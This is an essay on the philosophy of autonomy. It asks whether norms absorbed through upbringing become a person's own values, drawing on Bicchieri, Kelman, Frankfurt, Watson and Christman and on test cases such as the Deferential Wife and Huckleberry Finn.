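# Whether Internalized Social Norms Become a Person's Own Values

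## Absorbed norms, personal values and four test cases

People pick up most of their norms from family, religion, class and culture, years before they can judge them. Philosophers of autonomy, who study what it takes to govern oneself, ask whether such a norm can become a person's own value or remains something that other people put there. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, ranks the problem of socialisation among the most intractable in the field because autonomous action should come from the self, yet the self often seems to be a product of outside influence.

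Ruth, Daniel and Naomi grew up on the same street, and all of them keep Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of fasting, as their parents taught them to. An observer on the street would see no difference between them, but they fast for different reasons. Ruth fasts because the neighbours would talk if they saw her eating; when she is abroad on business that day, she has lunch. Daniel would fast even alone in a hotel. He stopped believing years ago that the fast has any point, but eating on that day makes him feel that he has betrayed his father. Naomi fasts because she thinks that people owe God and one another an honest account of the year, and that hunger helps her to give it.

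### Norms, compliance and internalization

These cases share a social norm, which is a rule of behaviour that people in a group follow and expect one another to follow. Ruth's fasting is compliance, which means following a norm only because of expected reward, punishment or disapproval. Daniel and Naomi have internalized the norm. Internalization is the process by which a person comes to follow a norm without outside pressure. The term does not settle whether the norm is then the person's own, and Daniel's case shows why it should not. Psychologists call his condition introjection, which means following a norm from guilt, shame or the need for approval, without accepting its point.

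A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or upholding and uses to judge her own and others' actions. Naomi values the fast and Daniel does not, but she learned her conviction in much the same way as he learned his guilt, so we can also ask whether her conviction is her own.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has worked out more exactly what a social norm is. On her account, as Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, presents it, people who follow a social norm have a preference for conforming that depends on what they expect of others. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of that book, contains the full definition. A rule R for situations of type S is a social norm in a population P if a large enough part of P consists of people who

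- know that R exists and applies to situations of type S, and
- prefer to conform to R in those situations, on condition that (a) they believe that enough others conform, and (b) they believe that enough others expect them to conform, and may be ready to punish or reward them.

Bicchieri calls (a) an empirical expectation and (b) a normative one. To follow the norm, some people need only (b) without the sanctions, because they accept that others are entitled to expect this of them. Others need the threat of sanctions. Her definition is narrower than the everyday one in that it covers only situations where private interest conflicts with a possible joint gain. It is also wider, because a norm can exist when hardly anyone follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if their expectations were met.

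Bicchieri tests what a preference depends on by imagining that the expectations around it have changed. Someone who tells the truth almost automatically can ask whether he would still do so if people systematically lied, and he may discover for the first time that he would not. Ruth would stop fasting as soon as the people on her street did. Naomi would presumably fast alone, in which case her motive is no longer a social norm in Bicchieri's sense and is closer to a moral rule, which need not rest on expectations about other people. Daniel is harder to classify. Bicchieri allows that a norm may enter a person's system of values, so that breaking it brings guilt and remorse, but she holds that these feelings only reinforce the tendency to conform and are never its sole or ultimate cause. If Daniel would fast in a city where nobody else did and nobody cared, then either he is a counterexample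 to her claim or he is still responding to his father's expectation.

This test is useful, but it measures how much a person's behavior depends on other people, not whether the value is the person's own. A man who shares fairly only when others do may fully endorse that policy on reflection, while a woman may keep a rule even on a desert island because her parents frightened her into it when she was four.

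An outsider also cannot tell from behaviour whether a norm has become a person's own value. Bicchieri imagines a community in which most women dislike wearing the veil and do not think that anyone ought to wear it, except to stay out of trouble. Each wears it because she believes that many others think she ought to. Each may then take the other women's veils as a sign of deep religious conviction and conclude that she alone has doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri offers the example as a possible mechanism, not a survey finding, but it shows that everyone can follow a norm that hardly anyone believes in. Asking people for their reasons is only partly helpful, because much compliance is automatic. Bicchieri argues that people sometimes obey with no obvious incentive and no commitment to what the norm stands for, and so rejects the common view that they conform either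 from fear of sanctions or because they have internalized the norm. A fourth neighbour, for example, might fast simply because it is that day of the year.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman classified social influence by why a person accepts it. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) looks back on the model he built fifty years earlier. He started with two categories, public conformity and private acceptance. In his doctoral research, seventh-grade pupils heard a message about comic books that contradicted their own opinions and then wrote essays on the subject. Pupils who had strong encouragement and an assured reward for agreeing conformed most in their essays, while pupils with a freer choice changed their attitudes more. Kelman came to think that two categories were too few, because in religious conversion, brainwashing and some childhood socialization, beliefs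 do change but still depend on outside support.

Kelman distinguished three processes by which a person accepts influence. In compliance, she accepts it to get a favourable reaction from someone else. In identification, she accepts it to keep up a relationship by which she defines herself, either by meeting the expectations of her role or by modelling herself on another person. In internalization, she accepts it because the new behaviour fits her own system of values. In this model, compliant behaviour appears only under surveillance, and behaviour adopted through identification appears only when the relationship is on the person's mind. Internalized behaviour appears whenever the values behind it are relevant, unless other values or the demands of the situation override it.

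Kelman tested this in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards and punishments, another as attractive, another as credible, and the speaker on the control tape as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires: one when the speaker could see their answers, one when he was on their minds but could not see their answers, and one when neither was true. The powerful speaker influenced answers only when he could see them, the attractive speaker only when the students had him in mind, and the credible speaker on all three questionnaires.

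This is good evidence that the three processes differ, at least for opinions that a single recording has just changed. It bears less directly on norms that people absorb over a whole childhood, and Kelman acknowledges that he designed the original model around one-time, one-way messages. There is also a difficulty in carrying his definition over to the philosophical question. Kelman's internalization already includes a fit with the person's own values, where the broader sense of the word does not, and it takes for granted that she has such values for the new norm to fit. A five-year-old learning to fast has hardly any. By the time Naomi has a system of values, the fast is part of it. (Identification also has another meaning in this literature. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses it for the relation to a desire that makes the desire one's own, and the word has that meaning from here on.)

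### What autonomy requires

Autonomy means governing oneself by motives and values that are one's own. Immanuel Kant treated it as a moral idea. He held that the will gives itself the moral law and that feelings and habits are outside interference, so on his view most of what a person absorbs from a family or a culture does not count as autonomous. The modern debate concerns personal autonomy, which extends to any part of a life, and began with work by Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Freedom, a related idea, means that nothing stops a person from acting as she wants, whereas autonomy concerns the wants themselves.

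The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions in most theories of autonomy into two families, competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities that a self-governing person needs, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns what makes a desire or value her own. Frankfurt asks whether she endorses the desire, and John Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from it if she reflected on how she came to have it. Daniel may be as competent as anyone on his street, but it is unclear whether the norm that motivates him is his own.

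Philosophers also differ over whether they are calling a person's whole life autonomous or only part of it. Someone with a helpless addiction to cigarettes may run the rest of her affairs perfectly well. The question about absorbed norms is usually about one norm in one person, but when that norm governs marriage, work and worship, it can be hard to separate from the question about her whole life. Philosophers use different thresholds too. Basic autonomy is the minimal standing of someone who is responsible and can speak for herself, and any plausible account of it has to include most adults who do not live with a debilitating illness or under oppressive constraint. Ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody reaches, so saying that Naomi falls short of it is a very weak criticism of her.

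A deeper division is between procedural and substantive theories. Under a procedural, or content-neutral, theory, any value can be a person's own if she reached it or holds it in the right way. A substantive theory also requires certain values, attitudes to oneself or social conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* separates strong versions, on which nobody can autonomously prefer to be a slave or a subordinate, from weak ones, which don't restrict the content of preferences but require something like self-respect. Proceduralists distinguish ruling oneself from ruling oneself well, since people can make bad choices that are fully theirs. Their opponents reply that a good procedure may be worth little to someone who formed her preferences under other people's command. But theorists who take this view may end up reserving the word "autonomous"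 for ways of life they happen to approve of.

Everyone in the debate can accept that social relations help cause autonomy. Parents, teachers and friends supply the language, confidence and habits of reflection that self-government requires, and a bad upbringing can stunt them. Some philosophers go further and make social relations constituents of autonomy, so that living in certain conditions is part of what being autonomous is. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person has actual power over the important decisions in her life, which a slave lacks however clearly he thinks and however calmly he accepts his position. Theories that give social relations either role are called theories of relational autonomy. The difference between the roles matters for absorbed norms. If relations are only causes, a person could in principle go through an oppressive upbringing without losing the mental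 capacities that autonomy requires. If they are constituents, having those capacities may not be enough to make her autonomous.

### Four cases

Four characters serve as tests for the theories.

The Deferential Wife comes from *Servility and self-respect* (Hill 2012), an essay that first appeared in 1973. She wears what her husband likes, entertains the guests he chooses and moves to a new city for his career, and he does not defer to her in other matters in return. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She agrees that women are men's equals. *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate* (Daventry 2020) quotes at length the passage in which she is happy and proud to serve her family because she believes that this is a woman's proper role.

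In Susan Wolf's thought experiment, JoJo grows up at the side of his father, the sadistic dictator of a small country, and adopts his father's values. As an adult he has people jailed, tortured or killed on a whim, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he firmly answers yes. Wolf devised the case to ask whether JoJo is morally responsible. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) addresses the same question, but the case has also become a test for autonomy.

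The fashion student is Paul Benson's example. She is eighteen, does very well at college, has many friends and leads a full life, but she regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure, apparently because she has absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance.

The observant believer was raised in her parents' religion and still keeps its fasts, prayers and rules of dress. She is a competent adult who knows people who live differently, and she has never wanted to join them. Christman describes a similar woman, who accepts a subservient position out of sincere religious devotion, but the observant believer need not be subservient to anyone.

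Nobody coerces any of the four. JoJo's values harm his victims, while those of the Deferential Wife and the fashion student harm the people who hold them. It is not clear that the observant believer's values harm anyone, which makes her case a useful check. Anyone who argues that the other three's values are not their own because of how they grew up must either explain what was different about her childhood or conclude that her faith is not her own either.

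People commonly think that others, however well-meaning, should not interfere with a choice rooted in the chooser's own values, even if it is foolish. If the values are not hers, interference seems easier to justify. Some philosophers object to substantive theories for this reason, although Daventry argues that respect gives no reason to prefer content-neutral theories. Similarly, an essay in The Philosopher about aid to poor women says it is controversial and potentially harmful to suppose that outsiders may override the women's desires because the women do not know what is good for them. The same problem arises with consent. If the Deferential Wife's agreement to move house or to have sex expresses only what others trained her to want, it is doubtful how much that agreement permits. A value learner, an AI system that infers what people value from their choices, statements or judgments,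 would also need a policy on internalized norms. It could treat the norm as evidence of what Bicchieri's veiled women value, and be mistaken. If it corrected for social pressure instead, it might wrongly discount the observant believer's faith.

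## Frankfurt's view that endorsement makes a norm one's own

Suppose Daniel would like to be rid of the guilt that stops him eating on Yom Kippur, while Naomi would be dismayed to find that she no longer cared about the fast. Harry Frankfurt built his account of ownership on differences of this kind. He thought that people's attitudes to their desires determine which of those desires are really their own. He published the idea in 1971 and revised it for more than thirty years, largely because critics kept asking why a person's attitude to a desire should count for more than the desire itself.

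### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from doing it, such as eating, fasting or phoning one's mother. People often have several that conflict, and Frankfurt calls the one that moves a person all the way to action the person's "will". A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, so before the craving arrives he might sensibly make sure that he can't get any.

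The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to move him to act. Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions are essential to being a person, and he calls a creature that has desires but no such volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults may be at times. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

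Frankfurt illustrates the model with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. When he gives in, he can intelligibly say that the force that moved him was not his own, although in a literal sense both desires are his. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, but he does not care which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. In 1971 Frankfurt held that a person identifies with a desire by forming a second-order volition in its favour, as the willing addict does with his craving and the unwilling addict does with his desire to refrain.

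The willing addict matters for absorbed norms because his case shows that a desire can belong to someone who has no power to change it. He could not get rid of his craving if he tried. Frankfurt concludes that the addict's will is not free, since it would be the same whatever he wanted it to be. Yet the addict takes the drug freely, and he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him to act.

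Elena's parents brought her up to put family duty first. She now has the offer of a good job in another country, but her father is ill, and she wants both to take the job and to stay near him. If she wants the wish to stay to be the one she acts on, then in staying she acts on a norm of her own, even though her parents instilled it and even if she could not shake it off. If she wants to act on the wish to go, and stays only because her guilt is too strong, she is in the position of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. If she does not care which wish she acts on, neither is more truly hers, however carefully she plans the move or her father's care.

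Most people never examine their norms in this way, and Frankfurt does not ask them to. Some people are kind, and want to be, without thinking about it. Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, goes further and treats identification as the default. A person usually accepts what she finds in herself, whether with approval or weary resignation, and her acceptance makes it hers. A small child cannot yet do this. On this view, an absorbed norm becomes a person's own at some point as she grows up, quite possibly without her noticing, unless part of her resists it.

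If she does resist it, the norm no longer gives her any reason to follow it. Frankfurt denies that merely having a desire gives a person any reason to satisfy it. A father who feels a sudden, inexplicable urge to kill his beloved son does not have even a weak reason to do so, because he does not accept the urge. If Daniel disowns his guilt in the same way, it gives him no reason to fast, though it may still keep him from eating.

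### Why Frankfurt thinks the causes are irrelevant

Elena's parents probably shaped her second-order volition as well as her first-order desire. They taught her to feel the pull of family and to admire people who give way to it. Frankfurt can accept this because he thinks a person takes responsibility for a trait by identifying with it now, whether or not she produced it. He rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters to the extent that their own earlier choices helped to form them. For Frankfurt, someone who deliberately cultivated a habit but now renounces it and struggles against it is responsible for having started it but no longer for its persistence.

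Frankfurt applies this view even when someone deliberately interferes with another person's desires. In 1971 he considered a willing addict whom somebody else had addicted on purpose, and concluded that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who press separate light switches at the same moment, when either switch would have turned on the light. In a much later reply to John Martin Fischer, quoted in *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018), he wrote that a manipulator could give someone an entirely new character and she would still be responsible for what she did with it. Frankfurt saw no relevant difference between natural causes and another person's designs, since circumstances beyond our control form all of us anyway.

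Cyr defends this by arguing that anyone who acts freely must have done so for a first time, and that she then acted from a character and preferences she had not chosen. If that lack of control ruled out freedom, nobody could ever begin to act freely. By the same reasoning, if a value had to come from a self that had already chosen its values, no child could acquire a first one.

On Frankfurt's view, values instilled in childhood can readily count as a person's own. Naomi's fast can be her own even though she learned it from her parents, and so can the observant believer's faith. JoJo's cruelty is his own too, since he firmly wants to be the man his father made him. But the argument from beginnings shows only that a person need not have controlled her whole formation to own her values, which is less than Frankfurt needs. A critic can agree and still hold that some ways of forming a person,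 such as terror or implanting values, prevent ownership while ordinary upbringing does not. Christman makes personal history part of his test for this reason. Cyr also partly concedes the point, since he thinks that a manipulated person can pass the threshold for freedom and yet be less free than someone who had more say in what she is like.

### The regress and three attempts to stop it

If Elena's second-order volition makes her sense of duty her own motive, Frankfurt's theory should explain why the volition has that power. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. A person could also be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. A third-order desire might settle the matter, but the same question arises about that desire and every one above it. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's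 concept of identification*, sets out three possibilities: the levels go on forever, Frankfurt cuts them off arbitrarily, or something other than the hierarchy supplies the authority and the theory is incomplete.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. In 1971 he said that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question. Watson replied that this amounts only to refusing to go on. In 1987 Frankfurt answered with an analogy from arithmetic, which Peeters (2016) describes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who has added up a column of figures could check the total, then check that check, and so on forever. He may reasonably stop once his results agree and he expects further checks to agree too. Similarly, a person who has examined her desires and finds no disturbing conflict can decide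 which of them to endorse, and her decision makes that desire fully hers.

The analogy explains why it can be reasonable to stop asking, but not why the decision has authority. A sum has a correct answer whatever the person adding it up believes, and rechecking is useful because it tends to reveal mistakes. Chen points out that Frankfurt allows people to form second-order volitions capriciously or for no reason, so a person could decide without inner conflict and still decide arbitrarily. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, doubts that the model fits conflicts of desire. A person who chooses between two desires embraces one and outlaws the other, and she need not predict that every later review would confirm her choice. She might also favour A over B, B over C and C over A, in which case her decisions would not give her a consistent will.

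Decisions can also be alien to the person who makes them. David Velleman describes meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement, raising his voice and parting from him in anger. He later realises that his accumulated grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship. He had decided, in a sense, but he thinks his resentment made the decision. Absorbed norms raise a further difficulty. If Elena learned how to check her values from the same people who taught her those values, her checks may agree every time, much as a child who has memorised a faulty multiplication table gets the same wrong answer whenever he repeats the sum.

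By 1992 Frankfurt accepted that no deliberate mental act could make a desire a person's own, because she can always take a further attitude to that act. He proposed instead that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means having no tendency to change how things stand in her mind as a whole, rather than feeling pleasure or judging that all is well. This stops the regress, because the absence of a tendency is not another attitude that needs endorsement. Frankfurt adds that the lack of interest in change must come from her understanding of how things are with her, to exclude people who are content only because they never think.

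The drawback is that owning a norm becomes a matter of being settled about it, and people can become settled for many reasons. Peeters objects that this fits badly with Frankfurt's own picture of a person as someone who actively takes charge of her motives. Endorsement also requires very little, since, as Holton stresses, Frankfurt means acceptance and not approval. A person can therefore identify with a desire she thinks trivial or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with each reading of identification. If identifying with a trait only means acknowledging it as part of oneself, people can identify with addictions and with traits that others have imposed on them. If it means approving of the trait, people fail to own many faults that are plainly theirs. The difficulty extends to norms. Suppose that Daniel, at sixty, has stopped fighting his guilt and shrugs at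 it each autumn. Frankfurt would have to say that the norm is now his, but it seems at least as natural to say that he has given up. The Deferential Wife is happier than Daniel, but her case raises the same worry because no part of her seems to want a change.

Satisfaction may also be too demanding. Many people who put family first do so with regrets and some resentment. If ownership requires that they have no conflicting desires, few will own their most important norms. Chen therefore separates weak identification, in which a person endorses a desire while still feeling torn, from strong identification, in which the conflict is gone. Chen holds that weak identification is enough for ownership and that this distinction explains why freedom comes in degrees. This fits Elena's case well if she stays and still wonders about the job. But it raises the question of authority again, because some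 of her desires still oppose the one she endorses.

Frankfurt's last answer starts from caring. Someone who idly flicks a crumb off the table may be willing to act on that desire, but he would not mind if it vanished. To care about something, Frankfurt argues, is to want to go on wanting it, to count it as a lapse if the desire fades, and to be ready to revive it. Love is a form of caring that a person cannot start or stop by deciding to, and what she loves limits what she can bring herself to do. Frankfurt calls these limits volitional necessities. They make some choices unthinkable for her, even though she has the strength and skill to carry them out.

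A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, and the importance of that difference would need justifying in turn, so nobody can establish by reasons alone that anything is important. Frankfurt ends this regress with a fact about what the person actually cares about. If Elena cannot bring herself to leave her father, and would be horrified to find that she could, then on his view she does not have to justify staying by any further standard.

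The unwilling addict can't help himself either, so inability alone does not make a desire one's own. The lover differs from him because she endorses her love and wants it to last, while he wants his craving gone. Her attitude to her desire therefore still matters, but it is now part of the caring, not a higher-level attitude whose authority must come from somewhere else. This is the best of Frankfurt's three answers. It still allows socialization to give people values that count as their own, and he did not mean to rule this out. Frankfurt holds that a few concerns, such as staying alive, being healthy and having some contact with other people, belong to human nature and do not come from social prescription or cultural habit. But he also says that love can have any cause, and that people can love a group, a moral ideal or a tradition. On his account, a family that succeeds in making its children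 love the family has given them ends of their own.

### Watson's values and Bratman's reasons

Watson rejected Frankfurt's appeal to a hierarchy of desires, because people deciding what to do generally ask which course of action is most worth taking, and only rarely which of their desires they want to act on. He therefore distinguished motives by their source. To value something is to think it good, whereas a desire can arise and persist whatever one thinks. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without valuing this at all. Watson suggested that a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

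Watson applied this to upbringing. Someone may feel reluctant and guilty about moving away from her family merely because of how she grew up. Another person may recoil from divorce although he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Both might express the feeling in moral language, but Watson groups it with hunger and lust because it does not depend on what they now judge to be right. This explains Daniel's case clearly, and arguably better than Frankfurt's view does. Daniel may have accepted his guilt, but he does not think the fast is worth keeping.

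Watson's view also avoids an endless regress. A person can reject some of her values from the standpoint of others, but if she set them all aside at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge. His view is weakest where it relies on what a person would say in a cool moment, because a thorough upbringing supplies judgements as well as feelings. A woman whose parents taught her that daughters owe obedience may coolly describe such obedience as her idea of a good life. Watson later conceded another problem with his view, that people sometimes fully embrace an action they do not think is best.

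Michael Bratman holds that a person identifies with a desire when she decides to treat it as giving her a reason, and does treat it that way when she reasons and plans. Elena identifies with family duty if she counts her father's illness as a reason to refuse the job and arranges the next few years around it. If she thinks of her guilt only as an obstacle, like a fear of flying, she does not identify with it. Holton observes that once Frankfurt appealed to decisions, he had moved close to this model and away from trying to explain everything by desires. Bratman's proposal makes identification easier to recognise, since it appears in a person's deliberations and plans over time. Like Watson's, the proposal leaves open where the person learned what to treat as a reason.

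### When the principles are the socialized part

Irving Thalberg and Marilyn Friedman thought that Frankfurt might have it backwards, because a person's higher-order attitudes may be the most socialized thing about her. Parents, preachers and teachers not only produce urges but also teach the principles, ideals and habits of self-criticism that people use to judge their own desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the point, oppression can taint someone's reflective judgements as much as her everyday desires, and what passes for reflection is often rationalization.

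In a 1986 essay, Friedman illustrated the objection with a housewife who believes that a woman's place is in the home. She is frustrated and miserable there, and she regards these feelings as failings to overcome. On Frankfurt's 1971 model, her principles are her own and her frustration is external to her. Friedman suggested that the frustration may instead be the best evidence of what the woman herself wants, and that the principles may be what others have taught her to say. Friedman wanted a person's feelings to be able to correct her principles, as well as the reverse.

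A Frankfurtian can reply that the later theory does not make the woman's principles more her own than her frustration. If she is miserable in her role, she has a strong tendency towards change, so she is not satisfied in Frankfurt's sense and has not wholeheartedly identified with the role. Frankfurt would say that she has yet to make up her mind. A Frankfurtian can also reply that if causes are irrelevant to ownership, learning her principles from others does not make them any less hers. Her frustration has a social history too. She may want a career because she grew up among people who admired careers, and failing to endorse a feeling does not make it more authentic.

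The reply shows that Friedman cannot simply swap the levels and declare the lower one to be the real self. But Frankfurt would also let the woman resolve her conflict by disowning her frustration for good, provided that she ended up settled, and Friedman's case makes that look like a defeat. Velleman raises a similar doubt using the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. In Velleman's reading, which Peeters reports, the man fell ill because he tried to cut himself off from his hatred, which is much what Frankfurt recommends to people in conflict. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a feeling from consciousness, whereas someone who disowns a feeling can remain fully aware of it. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle which side the housewife should disown. *Life as an Adjunct* objects more generally that traditional theories of autonomy place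 the source of such conflicts in individual women's minds, so that each woman has to deal alone with a tension that has structural causes.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder use a case from fiction that is harder for Frankfurt. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has grown up in a slave society and accepts its rules. He believes that helping Jim escape is stealing from Jim's owner, who never harmed Huck, and he resolves to turn Jim in. But when two armed men looking for runaways ask who is on his raft, he finds that he can't tell them. He lies to protect Jim, then scolds himself for being weak. On Frankfurt's 1971 model, Huck resembles an unwilling addict, because he acts on a desire he doesn't endorse, even though the desire is a kind one. Arpaly and Schroeder are mainly interested in praise, and they argue that Huck deserves it because his concern for Jim is deeply integrated into his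 character. If they are right, the motive he condemns expresses him better than the norm he endorses.

The easiest reply is to point to a later chapter, where Huck writes a letter betraying Jim, thinks about their time together and tears it up, although he believes he will go to hell for it. By then Huck wants his loyalty to Jim to move him, even though he thinks it wicked. Frankfurt can say that this loyalty is Huck's own, because he never required a second-order volition to be a moral judgement. The case is harder for Watson, who ties ownership to what a person judges to be good.

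The earlier scene needs a different reply, because at that point Huck has not sided with his loyalty. In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt describes a case that closely fits the scene, in which someone thinks an action is appropriate or even mandatory but finds, when the moment comes, that he cannot go through with it. If Huck loves Jim, betraying Jim is unthinkable for him, and this shows what he cares about more reliably than his opinions on property do. But Huck takes his inability for cowardice and wishes he had more courage, so he lacks the willing attitude to his own caring that was supposed to distinguish love from compulsion. Frankfurt can say that Huck misunderstands himself and is already committed to Jim in ways he has not noticed. In that case, a person can own a motive that he sincerely rejects, and what he says when he reflects on an absorbed norm no longer settles whether the norm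 is his.

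## Christman's test of personal history and non-alienation

Frankfurt considers only the attitudes a person has now, so on his view two people with identical minds must own the same values. Alfred Mele devised a case against this. Ann is a philosophy professor who works twelve hours a day and enjoys it, and she came to value her work this much over many years. Her colleague Beth is equally gifted, but after long reflection she has decided that other parts of life matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth becomes Ann's psychological twin, with the same priorities, the same satisfaction with them and the same ability to think about them.

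Most readers judge that Ann owns her devotion to philosophy and that Beth does not own hers. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, considers twin cases perhaps the most compelling examples for a historical theory of autonomy, on which ownership depends partly on how a value arose. Frankfurt would deny that Ann and Beth differ. David Shoemaker replies instead that a mind-controlled person cannot reflect critically on the implanted values or change them. Weimer answers that brainwashers can leave this ability intact and make the new values so central that their victim judges the rest of her life by them and seldom questions them. The case matters for absorbed norms because parents who teach a child that family comes first may do much the same.

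There is less agreement on what the judgement about Beth shows. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, nearly everyone in the free will debate feels that a manipulated person is unfree. Some attribute this feeling to the person's lack of ultimate control over her actions, others to the damage that manipulation does to her mind. If lack of ultimate control is the explanation, it also counts against Ann's freedom, since she did not create herself either. Unlike a child, Beth already had considered values for the dean to destroy, so we can learn less about upbringing from her case than it first seems.

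### The three conditions of 1991

John Christman wanted a theory that could distinguish between the twins without treating every upbringing as a threat to autonomy. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) starts from the premise that nobody is self-made, so outside influence alone cannot make a value alien. He also denies that inner harmony is enough to make a value one's own. Friedman had suggested that a person is autonomous when her desires, standards and principles have come to fit together, with no level taking priority over the others. Christman objects that conditioning could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life, that came entirely from other people.

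Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman proposed instead. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if

1. she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not occur, or would not have occurred, under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
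3. her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality means, roughly, that a person has no obvious contradictions among her beliefs and no circular preferences. Christman doesn't require objectively good reasons for the desire, because he thinks that would separate autonomy from the judgements of actual people. He also doesn't rule out any particular way of acquiring a desire. He argues that, for any process a critic names, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about in that way. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her is an ordinary example. Ann passes condition 1, but Beth fails it because she would have resisted the brainwashers if she had known about them.

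Mele objected that a desire's history is not enough to make it autonomous. In his example, Alice, an expert on addiction, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain effects at first hand. Once addicted, she concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and that she ought to get rid of the craving, but she can't. She did not resist the development of her desire, so it is autonomous under Christman's 1991 conditions for as long as it lasts. Mele thinks it plainly is not. He distinguishes developing a desire autonomously from possessing it autonomously, and both from being autonomous about its influence on what one does. He proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge that shedding it would be best.

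This addition handles absorbed norms sensibly. A woman may gladly adopt her mother's rule of never refusing a relative, decide at fifty that the rule is foolish, and find that she still cannot say no. The rule is no longer hers in the way it once was. Naomi may be equally unable to give up her fast, but she sees no reason to, so her inability does not count against the fast being her own.

Mele also noticed that Christman's rationality condition applied only to past reflection. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted it to cover the present too. In his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the model from desires to values, character traits and other states of mind, and admitted two remaining difficulties. The first is that what a person would have done had she reflected may depend on irrelevant accidents. The second is that she may feel differently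 about a trait than about its history. Christman gives the example of loving to play the piano but hating his crotchety old teacher's methods. If he would have resisted those lessons as a boy, the 1991 conditions seem to imply, implausibly, that his love of playing is not his own.

Mele later developed a historical theory that does not rely on guesses about what people would have done. As Weimer explains it, a person does not authentically hold a value if it arose by bypassing her capacities to control her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her principles. The theory fits Beth well, but it is less clear how it applies to a small child, who has few capacities to bypass and acquires them partly through the same upbringing that instills her values.

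### The five conditions of 2009

Christman dealt with the piano example by changing when the reflection takes place. He now considers how a person would respond today to a value she already has, knowing how she acquired it. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he stresses that her attitude to the value matters, not her attitude to its history. Someone may think his parents were too strict and still accept how he turned out. But suppose a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt.

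The full version appears in Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, and Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes it in full. It covers what Christman calls basic organizing values and commitments. A person is autonomous relative to such a value if

1. she is competent to form effective intentions to act on it;
2. she has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives;
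3. were she to reflect on it critically, at length and in a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the processes that gave rise to it,
4. she would not be alienated from it, in the sense of feeling and judging that it cannot remain part of an acceptable story of her life, organised by her practical identity over time; and
5. no reflection-distorting factors would constrain this imagined reflection.

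The observant believer meets condition 1 if her faith can guide what she does. She plans her working day around her prayers, explains her diet to colleagues and carries out what she decides. A man so tormented by scruples that he can never settle what his religion requires might fail this condition. Condition 2 requires only a general ability to step back from one's motives and assess them. The believer can meet it even if she has used this ability when changing her career or politics but never applied it to her religion.

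The imagined reflection in condition 3 has to be long and varied enough that a bad week, or one conversation with a persuasive atheist, would not decide the result. It also has to take into account how she came to believe, including that she would probably have had another faith, or none, in a different family, and perhaps that her grandmother frightened her with stories about hell. She may consider one commitment at a time, which Christman calls piecemeal reflection. He does not expect anyone to inspect her whole self from outside.

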